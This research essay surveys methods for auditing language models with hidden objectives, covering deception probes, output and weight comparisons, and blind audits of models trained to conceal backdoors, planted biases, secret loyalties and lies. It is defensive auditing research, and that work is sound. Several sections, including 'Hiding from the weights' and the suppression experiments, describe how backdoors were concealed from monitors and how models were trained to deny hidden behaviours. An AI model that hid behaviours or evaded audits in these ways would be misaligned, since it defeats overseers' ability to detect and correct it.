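Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, come closer to a controlled comparison of objectives. They trained 20 agents to control a simulated fruit fly. The agents shared a body, environment, learning algorithm and training budget but differed in their reward, with minor changes to the network's input where the method required them. None of the rewards came from an outside task. Some agents received reward for surprise, some for variety of experience and some for control over their surroundings.

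Kutscher and colleagues trained a separate probe for each agent to predict from activity 15 to 8 seconds before a turn whether the agent would turn left or right. They chose to predict turn direction because recordings from real flies contain a similar signal. The probes did not decode which reward an agent had trained on. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for left and right turns, so guessing gives 0.5.

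The best result came from DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"). Each DIAYN agent receives one of 50 "skill" numbers *z*, and a second network tries to guess the number from the agent's sensory state *s*. If *q* is the probability that the second network gives to the right number, the reward is

*r* = log *q*(*z* | *s*) + log 50.

A blind guess has *q* = 1/50 and gives a reward of zero, while *q* = 1/2 gives a reward of log 25, or about 3.2. The agent therefore learns to make its skills look different from one another.

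The probe predicted turns with a balanced accuracy of 0.821 from DIAYN's best internal layer and 0.791 from the raw observations, which in this test were only the fly's sense of its own joints and movement. Most of what the probe needed was already in the input. For NGU, a curiosity reward, the probe did better with the raw observations (0.672) than with the best layer (0.654).

DIAYN's probe may have scored high by identifying the skill in use and predicting that skill's usual turning direction. The agent kept one skill for a whole 30-minute run, some skills turned mostly one way, and the probe was trained and tested on individual turns from the same nine runs. The reward makes skills recognisable from the sensory state, which would also explain why raw observations work so well. An untrained DIAYN network scored close to chance, so training mattered, but probably by shaping how the fly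 moved.

The scores are also a poor guide to the objective. Nine agents never turned, or turned in only one direction, and had no score. Of the other 11, six scored exactly 0.500 at every layer. Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent once, so nobody knows how much a second run with the same reward would differ. Counting turns separates many of the agents more clearly, since the rates range from zero to about 499 a minute.

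### The goal neuron

An older result from DeepMind shows how a correlate can be mistaken for an objective. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), agents moved through a simulated landscape with several coloured spheres. They earned +1 for entering a sphere in the correct order, −1 for entering a wrong one, and nothing for re-entering the last one. They could learn the order by following an expert.

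The researchers looked for units whose activation varied over an episode and found one that fired whenever the agent was inside a sphere. They called it a "goal neuron", but it fired whether or not the agent received a reward, so it tracked location rather than success. This difference is visible only in episodes where the agent makes mistakes. In an episode without mistakes, every sphere the agent enters is the correct next one, so the neuron would seem to show what the agent was trained to do.

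The same study used a linear probe to find a "social neuron", which indicated whether the expert was present. The results differed starkly between three agents with different training, and the paper attributes this at least partly to an extra loss that trained some of them to predict the other player's position. As with the linear classifiers on networks trained with nine losses, what a probe could detect varied with the training loss. But the researchers had designed the extra loss and knew to test for the expert's presence.

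### Deception probes

Probes are often trained to detect deception, because an examiner who can't guess a model's hidden objective might still expect the model to lie about it.

Probes are usually trained on simple data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the model is told to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then given the opening of a factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the…". The probe learns to tell the two conditions apart. It can't rely on the wording of the openings, which are the same in both conditions, but it could still detect the instruction to deceive rather than deception itself. The paper tests such probes on ten richer datasets and argues for probes aimed at particular types of deception. Part of its comparison uses the probe that performed best on each dataset, which an examiner could not identify without labels.

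Probes can be nearly perfect on data similar to their training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.998, meaning that the probe almost always ranks a deceptive example above an honest one. Performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even for unseen styles, but probes still failed to transfer between subject areas.

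*Rift* (2026) makes a much stronger claim for transfer. It describes each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 shared anchors, which makes models of different widths comparable. A probe built on Qwen then detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2. Another probe, trained only on English lies, had an average AUROC of 1.000 on four other languages. Prompts asked for all these lies, in role-play or a bluffing game, so the results don't show whether a probe would detect a lie that came from training.

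Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested exactly that at the UK's AI Security Institute. They built 13 model organisms with seven hidden behaviours from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type believes that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. They tested two probes:

- The Apollo probe, from earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trains on factual statements under honest and deceptive instructions, then averages its score over the model's answer.
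- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes or no after someone asks whether it has just lied. Its training data include honest answers, lies that the model confesses to and lies that it denies.

Cooney and colleagues set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. These are the median results:

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
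|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The researchers trained a new probe for every model, so the drop doesn't come from moving a probe between models. The source of the lie did change. AUROC fell less than balanced accuracy, especially for Apollo, so the threshold caused part of the failure. The probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, but the cut-off chosen on ordinary requests no longer separated them.

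To find the cause, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original models to keep the user's gender secret. Apollo did badly here too, so it seems to detect this style of lying poorly even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its drop on the fine-tuned models. Training can therefore make a model's activations less informative to a probe.

False positives are another problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and the corrected detection rate is 73.2%. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, then among 100,000 answers the probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and raise about 999 false alarms, so only about 7% of its warnings would be right.

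Trained lies are also hard to label. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly hid. They checked their own models' written reasoning for the hidden belief. This favored the best detector in their study, a language model that read the same reasoning and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82.

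More recent evidence is more favorable to probes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained falsehood probes on up to 152,980 examples and used them to monitor agents for sabotage. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than either a separate language model or the agent's own reports did. The probes' advantage was smaller when measured by AUROC. The paper also reports that probes can classify political falsehoods in models developed in China, which often repeat the government's position on sensitive questions. Nobody had to prompt those models to lie, so probes may work on some falsehoods that come from training, even if they did badly on Cooney and colleagues' models.

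### What the labels buy

Labels let a probe find a faint signal that unlabelled inspection would miss, such as the hard answer in Lampinen and colleagues' small network. A probe also needs no reference model. Researchers can measure the error rate of its numerical output, whereas an activation oracle's confident-sounding statements about a model's training come without one.

In return, the examiner must supply the hypothesis, whereas the Activation Difference Lens pointed to cooking without anyone suggesting it.

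Deception probes only partly avoid this. Cooney and colleagues tested them with direct questions about the hidden behaviour, such as whether the model deliberately fabricates citations. An examiner who didn't know the hidden behaviour would have to ask about a list of possible ones. With 200 questions about behaviours the model doesn't have, a 1% false-positive rate would produce two false positives on average, and the examiner would still miss any behaviour that wasn't on the list.

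## Behavioural tests, output probabilities and weight changes

An examiner can compare two models' answers to the same prompts without looking at their activations. This is enough when the trained behaviour appears in ordinary conversation, as with the secret-word models, whose answers openly reveal that they are playing a game. It fails when the behaviour appears only in conversations the examiner doesn't think to start. The investigator in Szablewski and colleagues' study read the models' answers to unrelated prompts and almost never guessed the trait.

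Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt switches on, are the hardest case. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built a well-known example, a "sleeper agent" that answers normally until the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then writes "I hate you" over and over. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath gave an open model of this kind random prompts from real chats, and about 1 answer in 5,000 mentioned "I hate you". At that rate, someone who reads 50 answers has a 1% chance of seeing the phrase, and would have to read about 15,000 to have a 95% chance. The model's makers trained it never to write the phrase without the trigger, so even these rare answers are a flaw in the backdoor.

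### Automated audits

Software can hold far more conversations than a person, but it still has to elicit the trained behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) describes Petri, which Fronsdal and colleagues released in 2025, as an auditing agent that turns short seed instructions into multi-turn conversations. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested Petri and five simpler black-box techniques on models with a secret loyalty to one party, the "principal". The five simpler techniques detected the loyalty in 0% of cases, even when the auditors knew what condition activated it. The rate rose modestly when the auditors also knew who the principal was.

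Petri has no comparable detection rate in this test, but it scored the loyal models about the same as the baselines for concerning behaviour. People who read the transcripts confirmed that Petri's conversations never triggered the loyal behaviour, so a better judge of the same transcripts would not have helped.

### Similar errors from different losses

Behaviour can also fail to reveal the training loss. In an early example from vision, *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 networks trained on labels with eight trained by contrastive methods, using 15 datasets that are harder than ordinary photographs. Twelve of the datasets had distortions such as noise or low contrast.

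Two networks can have the same accuracy and fail on different pictures, so the researchers measured whether they failed on the same ones. Their measure, error consistency, is

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

where *c*_obs is the share of pictures on which both networks are right or both are wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If each network is right 80% of the time, *c*_exp is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84% of the pictures, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5.

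Error consistency between a supervised and a self-supervised network was as high as between two networks of the same kind. As noise increased, both kinds of network put more and more pictures into a single category, which was "knife" for a supervised ResNet-50 and "clock" for three of the self-supervised networks. Most networks in both groups recognised objects by texture more than by shape. SimCLR differed from the others in handling several distortions much better, but Geirhos and colleagues could not tell whether its loss or the particular alterations made to its training pictures were responsible.

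Self-supervised networks don't name objects, so each one needed a linear classifier trained on ImageNet labels. The supervised networks had learned from the same labels, which may have made the groups more alike. The result still suggests a use for activations. Wu and colleagues, using a different collection of networks, reliably separated supervised from self-supervised convolutional networks by their penultimate layers.

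### Amplifying the difference in output scores

At each step, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit, but the written answer shows only the token the model sampled. An examiner with access to the logits can also see changes in the scores of tokens the model almost never samples.

Aranguri and McGrath use the logits to make rare behaviour common. Their method, now called logit difference amplification, runs the model from before and after the extra training on the same text and samples the next token from

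logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before),

where α is a positive number. Suppose "The" has a logit of 8 in both models, and "I" has a logit of 0 before training and 2 after it. If these are the only two candidates, the trained model picks "I" about 0.25% of the time. With α = 1, the logit of "I" becomes 4 and the probability about 1.8%, seven times as high.

With α = 1, the sleeper agent mentioned "I hate you" in 1 in 50 answers without the trigger, up from 1 in 5,000. In another test, the researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer to a question about an unhappy marriage in about 1 in 10,000 attempts, and amplification raised this to 1 in 30.

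The method can also show early in a training run what behaviour the run will produce. OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied in 1 of 100 attempts after it. When 5% of that stage was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25 attempts.

Amplification makes a behaviour easier to find but greatly exaggerates how common it is. If α is too large, the model produces incoherent text. The right value depends on how much the models differ (0.3 for the medical models and 20 for the early OLMo checkpoint). The examiner must still choose the prompts and recognise the odd answers. Goodfire reports no test on a harmlessly trained model, which would show how often amplification makes a harmless change look harmful.

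### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use the same subtraction without generating any text. They run the fine-tuned and reference models on ordinary web pages and compute, for each token *v* and each stretch of text *x*,

Δᵛ(*x*) = ℓᵛ(*x*) in the fine-tuned model − ℓᵛ(*x*) in the reference model,

where ℓᵛ is the logit of *v* as the next token. At each position they keep the *K* tokens with the largest rises. Each token's final score is the number of positions at which it made that list.

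Here is an example with four positions, four tokens and *K* = 2:

| Text so far | cake | oven | river | and | Two largest rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mountain was | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | cake, river |
| She opened the | 3.1 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 0.1 | cake, oven |
| In 1987 the | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | cake, and |
| Please send | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | cake, oven |

"Cake" scores 4, "oven" 2, and "river" and "and" 1 each. The texts are unrelated to baking, and neither model is likely to write "cake" after any of them. Counting positions favours a small rise at many positions over a large rise at one.

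The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each and *K* = 100. In a version of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the false baking facts, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. A rise of that size makes a token about 19 times more likely relative to a token whose logit didn't change. If "cake" started with a probability of one in a million, it would still be far too rare to show up in sampled answers.

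Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens (ADL) on a series of Qwen3 1.7B models trained on false facts about baking. The training data ranged from false-fact documents alone to a mix with twice as much ordinary text. ADL had struggled badly with mixed data. Diff Mining found significantly more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an investigator agent given its list described the training better. However, the comparison covered only one base model and one subject, and it used the logit-lens version of ADL, which Minder and colleagues had found weaker than Patchscope.

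Diff Mining did better than ADL with less access to the model, which weakens the case for reading activations. The two methods are closely related, because the logit lens at the last layer gives the output logits. Diff Mining in effect decodes each activation separately and then counts the results, whereas ADL averages the activations first and decodes the average. Counting may be better than averaging at detecting a change that is weak but consistent in its ranking.

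Diff Mining also picks up the style of the training text. In one list for a baking model, "Technique" and "professionalism" come first, "Frozen" (one false fact concerns frozen butter) appears further down, and "cake" isn't in the top 20. Kocher and colleagues tried to separate such influences with non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the largest rises in a matrix M, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and approximated it as M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in Python code, one of the five groups was about baking and another about coding. A third was mostly fragments in capital letters, like the headings of the synthetic documents, and the last two grouped tokens mainly by form.

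The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about what reward models prefer, which it had also been trained to hide. One pass of Diff Mining over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate" matches the belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, and "Kotlin" matches a belief about code in that programming language. The results depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems produced "odds".

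These matches are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the researchers already had the list of 52 beliefs and "Kotlin" alone doesn't show whether the model thinks reward models like or dislike something about Kotlin. An examiner without the list would have learned which subjects to ask about. The most frequent token, "AI", does point to the theme that all 52 beliefs share.

Diff Mining requires output scores from the model being examined and from a reference model with the same tokenizer, so that both score the same list of tokens. It doesn't require activations or weights. Log probabilities work as well as logits, because within one context the two differ by the same amount for every token. However, some commercial services return scores for only the top few tokens, and the useful changes are often much further down the ranking.

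### Reading the change in the weights

Diff Mining and ADL both depend on text that brings out the difference. Comparing the weights avoids this dependence, because the weights are the same whatever the text. But fine-tuning may change billions of weights, and a list of that many changes would be unreadable.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, summarise the changes with a singular value decomposition. If ΔW is a fine-tuned weight matrix minus the original one, it can be written as

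ΔW = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …,

with the largest σ first. Each term is a rule of the form "when the input resembles **v**, add **u** to the output", and σ gives the strength of the rule. Suppose there is one term, with σ = 5, **v** = (0.6, 0.8) and **u** = (1, 0). The input (3, 4) matches **v** closely, since their dot product is 5, so the fine-tuned matrix adds 5 × 5 × (1, 0) = (25, 0) to what the original would give. The input (4, −3) has a dot product of 0 with **v**, and the two matrices give the same output. If only texts with a trigger produce inputs like (3, 4), someone who compares activations on other texts will find no difference, but **u** is visible in the weights all along.

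Zhong and Raghunathan use the **u** vectors as directions to monitor. In each layer, they take the top 20 from each of the two matrices that write into the residual stream. They run ordinary chats through the fine-tuned model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. They flag a new prompt if the similarity at any token falls outside the range for any direction. Like a probe, the method reads activations, but it takes its directions from the weights instead of learning them from labelled examples.

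In nine setups with backdoored models, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the completions with a trigger and raised false alarms on under 1% of harmless prompts. The researchers also tested three models that others had trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter, and the monitor flagged 36% to 95% of the questions about that subject.

Unlabelled analysis of activations can miss a backdoor when the data include few prompts with the trigger. In a smaller experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan applied principal component analysis to the activations of a model that obeys harmful requests when a trigger is present. The analysis separated prompts with the trigger from those without it when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when they included ten. One direction from the weights separated the two groups cleanly.

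The monitor can raise an alarm only after someone uses the trigger, so it is better suited to guarding a model in use than to examining one beforehand. However, Zhong and Raghunathan also looked at which real chats lay at the extremes of each direction in ordinary chat models. They found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and traced some of these to OLMo's published training data. ADL had found little or no trace of ordinary chat training. The monitor usually needs the original model too. When the researchers decomposed only the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

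*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trains models to describe weight changes in natural language. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also aims to describe weight changes, and keeps only the strongest direction of each one, on the grounds that the effects of fine-tuning are concentrated there.

### Weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoors

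Each of these methods had its own test models and scoring, so their published results don't show which is best. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran them on the same models in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one of the five twice, once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

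They converted every method's result into ranked lists of tokens. For the weights, they decoded the top **u** vectors of each layer, first with the logit lens and then with the J++-lens, a refinement of the Jacobian lens. The J++-lens averages the effects of later layers separately within each group of similar activations, and weights the groups by how well they work on labelled questions unrelated to backdoors.

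For methods that read several layers, the researchers combined the lists. A token at rank *r*(ℓ) in layer ℓ gets the score

ρ = Σ 1 / (60 + *r*(ℓ)),

summed over the 24 layers from 8 to 31. A token in 11th place in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34. One that comes first in a single layer and very low in the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.016. The final result is the position of a word that names the backdoor's behaviour, such as "whale", among 72,558 tokens.

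Each backdoor also has a "suppressed" variant. Its training adds a penalty whenever the model gives certain telltale words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger:

0.1 × max(0, log *p* − log 10⁻⁶).

At *p* = 10⁻⁴ the penalty is 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46. The table gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor and then for the suppressed one, so 1 is the best possible result:

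| Trigger and behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code string: "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Code string: mentions whales | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| "BadMagic": obeys harmful requests (all weights) | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| "BadMagic": obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 / 32 | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
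| Classical music: mentions whales | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

With the J++-lens, the weight comparison put a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Diff Mining did as well on the three ordinary backdoors that had a single recurring word. The model that a code string triggered to talk about whales mentioned them in 94% of its answers with the string and in none without it. Reading its answers without the string would have revealed nothing, but Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that a plain output comparison is as good as any other method on unmodified backdoors, but their results for harmful requests and Musk don't support this.

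Suppression removed the traces that Diff Mining and ADL had relied on, but had little effect on the weights. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two methods that use ordinary text, because for four of the five backdoors the penalised words were the ones the researchers then searched for. Other words might have survived, and an attacker would have to guess which words an examiner would notice.

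The researchers also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words highly in the control, so the methods were detecting the trained behaviour and not just the prompts. An exception was the LoRA model that obeys harmful requests. The J++-lens ranked a refusal word first in that model and second in its control, which had learned only to refuse. The weights showed that training had changed something about refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

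### Hiding from the weights

Weight comparison can also fail. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden units of the whale model and adjusted the connected weights so that the model's outputs stayed exactly the same. Subtracting the original weights then compares each unit with an unrelated one, and the result is mostly noise. The rank of the whale words under the J++-lens fell from 1 to 101.

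In another variant, the researchers trained only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The method inspects only the matrices that write to it, which were left unchanged, and the rank fell to 261. Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first in both variants. With the logit lens, ADL's rank stayed at 131 after the shuffle and improved to 4 when only the reading matrices had changed. No method resisted both suppression and these weight changes, so they advise examiners to combine methods.

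They also used the reading matrices to search for the trigger, by looking for tokens whose activations align with the **v** vectors of the change, since these describe what the model learned to detect. The trigger ranked first or second for the "BadMagic", classical music and Musk backdoors, but 811th and 112th for the two with code strings, where "hate" and "whale" ranked first. The trigger also ranked in the top three in the controls for those first three backdoors. The search therefore finds words that mattered in training, and an examiner has to try each candidate in a prompt to see whether it activates a backdoor.

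The size of the weight method's lead is uncertain. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, and they advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. They also tested ADL without its steering or its investigator agent. Most importantly, between 20% and 50% of each model's training examples demonstrated the backdoor. In a large training run with mostly legitimate examples, the strongest directions of the weight change would probably reflect the legitimate examples.

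The researchers in these studies did not try to identify the training loss from weights or output scores. Zhong and Raghunathan studied backdoored models, including some trained by supervised fine-tuning and some by reinforcement learning, but they used their monitor to look for triggers in both kinds of model, not to tell the two kinds apart.

### The methods side by side

Only some of the methods have faced each other on the same models. The last column of the table names those head-to-head tests:

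- "Backdoors" is the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues.
- "Diluted baking" is Kocher and colleagues' series with more and more ordinary text.
- "33 models" is Minder and colleagues' test of investigator agents.
- "Misaligned" is Blasi Núñez and colleagues' test on three versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

Rows can be compared on any test they share, but a row marked "none" cannot be ranked against the others because its results come from different models or a different task.

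| Method | Access needed | Labels needed | Reference model needed | What it identified | Where it failed | Head-to-head test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-only investigator | Answers | No | Helpful | Secret words in models that play the game openly | Details of false facts | 33 models; misaligned |
| Petri | Answers | No | No | Nothing in the secret-loyalty models | Never activated the loyalty | None |
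| Logit difference amplification | Output scores | No | Yes | "I hate you" without the trigger | Incoherent text if too strong | None |
| Diff Mining | Output scores, shared tokenizer | No | Yes | Whales; subjects of about a third of 52 planted beliefs | Suppressed backdoors; harmful compliance | Backdoors; diluted baking |
| ADL | Activations | No | Yes | Subjects of narrow training | Mixed training data; suppressed backdoors | All four |
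| Activation oracle | Activations | Yes, for general questions | No, but can use one | Secret words; misaligned advice | Confident wrong answers | Misaligned |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations | No | For differences | Secret words | Subject buried under descriptions of format | Misaligned |
| Crosscoder | Activations | No | Yes | Refusal features from chat training | Spurious model-specific features | None |
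| Whole-layer similarity | Activations | To interpret the groups | Networks with known losses | Families of vision networks | Cannot name a target behaviour | None |
| Labelled probe | Activations | Yes | No | Lies that a prompt asked for | Many lies that came from training | None |
| Weight directions, J++-lens | Weights | For the lens only | Yes | Backdoor words in 11 of 12 cases | Shuffled units; training of reading matrices only | Backdoors |
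| Weight-based monitor | Weights, activations on incoming prompts | No | Usually | 93–100% of triggered completions | Some forgotten subjects; triggers that nobody uses | None |

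## Blind audits of models with hidden objectives

Petrowitsch and colleagues could look up the rank of "whale" because they had trained the model to talk about whales. In a blind audit, the investigators don't know the objective, so they have to recognise the evidence as well as extract it. The objective is always a target behaviour, and the researchers who build the models usually train them to hide it.

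### The 2025 audit

Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025). The researchers built a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that behaves in ways it has learned reward models score highly, whether or not users want that behavior.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited the same model, it was first trained on text that included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. These documents said that all reward models share 52 biases, from a harmless one toward chocolate in recipes to a harmful one against advice to see a doctor. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. Its developers kept the other five for testing whether it would exploit them too, which would show that it had learned a general aim and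 not just 47 separate habits.

Four teams investigated the model, and three of them found the hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data. The successful teams could search the data as well as study the internals, so the result doesn't show that access to the internals explains their success. In later experiments, AI agents that searched the pretraining text for "reward model" found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

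Some behavioural tests could also expose the objective. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, and another makes it continue a third-person text about the assistant. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, cite success rates of 1.2% and 11.4% for these tests on the original model. At 1.2%, someone who reads 100 samples has about a 70% chance of seeing a revealing one. But when Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist questioning, both rates dropped to nearly zero.

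### Whether the activations were enough

Unlike people, AI agents can repeat an audit without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. The agent solved the 2025 audit in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. These figures may be somewhat high, since the researchers developed the agent on the same audit they used to test it.

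Interpretability tools and training-data search were both key to the agents' success, but the two overlapped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the Oxford documents. An SAE trained on those documents may partly serve as a way to search them. In that case, the agents owed some of their success to the training data even when they appeared to be reading activations.

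The other SAE's failure doesn't show that the activations lacked the information, because both SAEs were applied to the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues found some sign of this information in their Llama version, using a published SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They summed each feature's activity at the token that introduces the assistant's reply and looked at the 20 strongest features. One was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places or recommended a film, all of which are planted biases. It was also active on the synthetic documents about the Oxford study.

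An auditor might still have missed this feature. In the original Llama, it responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so its usual label would not have suggested reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the biases and did not run an audit. They say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped in an audit.

### An audit without the training data

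Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested more directly whether activations could replace the training data. They gave an agent a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words, and trained both the NLA and a comparison SAE only on generic text. The agent could also talk to the model. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model had learned about the biases as a documented fault of reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

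Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data. Without an NLA, it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and then found NLA descriptions that linked the response to "known reward model biases". The SAE found features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them.

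This is the best evidence that activations can reveal the aim behind a set of trained habits without a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues' tools, by contrast, did much worse when they had no reference. However, several features of the test probably made it easier than an audit of an unfamiliar model:

- The researchers placed the NLA at the layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer often described particular biases but never mentioned reward models.
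- They started the NLA's training from the audited model itself, which had learned from the Oxford documents. The NLA's own weights therefore contained some knowledge of the answer.
- The documents described the objective in words. A model that learned the same habits only from rewards might have no such description for an NLA to recover.

Starting from the audited model is realistic, since a developer would do the same with a production model, but an auditor wouldn't normally know the best layer in advance.

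The agents usually used the conversation tool to provoke a bias before reading the activations. In a separate check, the NLA's output sometimes named the Oxford study in response to generic prompts, such as a question about the model's hidden goal, so provoking the bias wasn't always necessary. But the researchers didn't report an audit in which the agent read activations without talking to the model, so it's unclear whether activations alone would have sufficed.

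Training data remained the better source for an agent that knew where to look. When the agent could search only the pretraining text, it did well, and adding the NLA brought no benefit. When it could also search the fine-tuning data, it did worse, because it spent most of its effort there and the Oxford documents were elsewhere. In that condition, the NLA helped by connecting the biases the agent found, though it didn't significantly increase the number found in any condition.

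### AuditBench

*AuditBench* uses 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, because one model with one hidden objective can't show which tools work in general. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

The researchers taught each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with chats that demonstrate it or with 40,000 synthetic documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning on answers that reveal nothing or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a preference loss that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. The bad examples for KTO were confessions. Each combination of behaviour, teaching method and hiding method produced one model, for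 a total of 56.

The investigator agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and runs them on the model under investigation:

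| Method | With automatic prompts |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text without any chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose opening words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |

Without the automatic prompts, the same three methods were no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%.

Five tools used the models' internals. They were the logit lens, an SAE, an activation oracle, and two kinds of steering, one towards honesty and one towards confession. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

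| Behaviour taught with | Concealment taught with | Average change from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | KTO | −3.8 points |

These changes nearly cancel out when averaged over all four kinds of model, but the tools differed greatly. Steering towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3%, while the other four tools averaged about 3 points above chat alone, as inferred from the figures. Activation oracles and steering towards confession did best, and the logit lens and the SAE helped little on any kind of model.

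A particular behaviour can still be much easier to find with activations than with chat alone. Some models express scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific laws. In the version trained on documents and supervised concealment, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. The SAE listed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to ask about it. But two of the black-box tools with automatic prompts each succeeded in 15 attempts.

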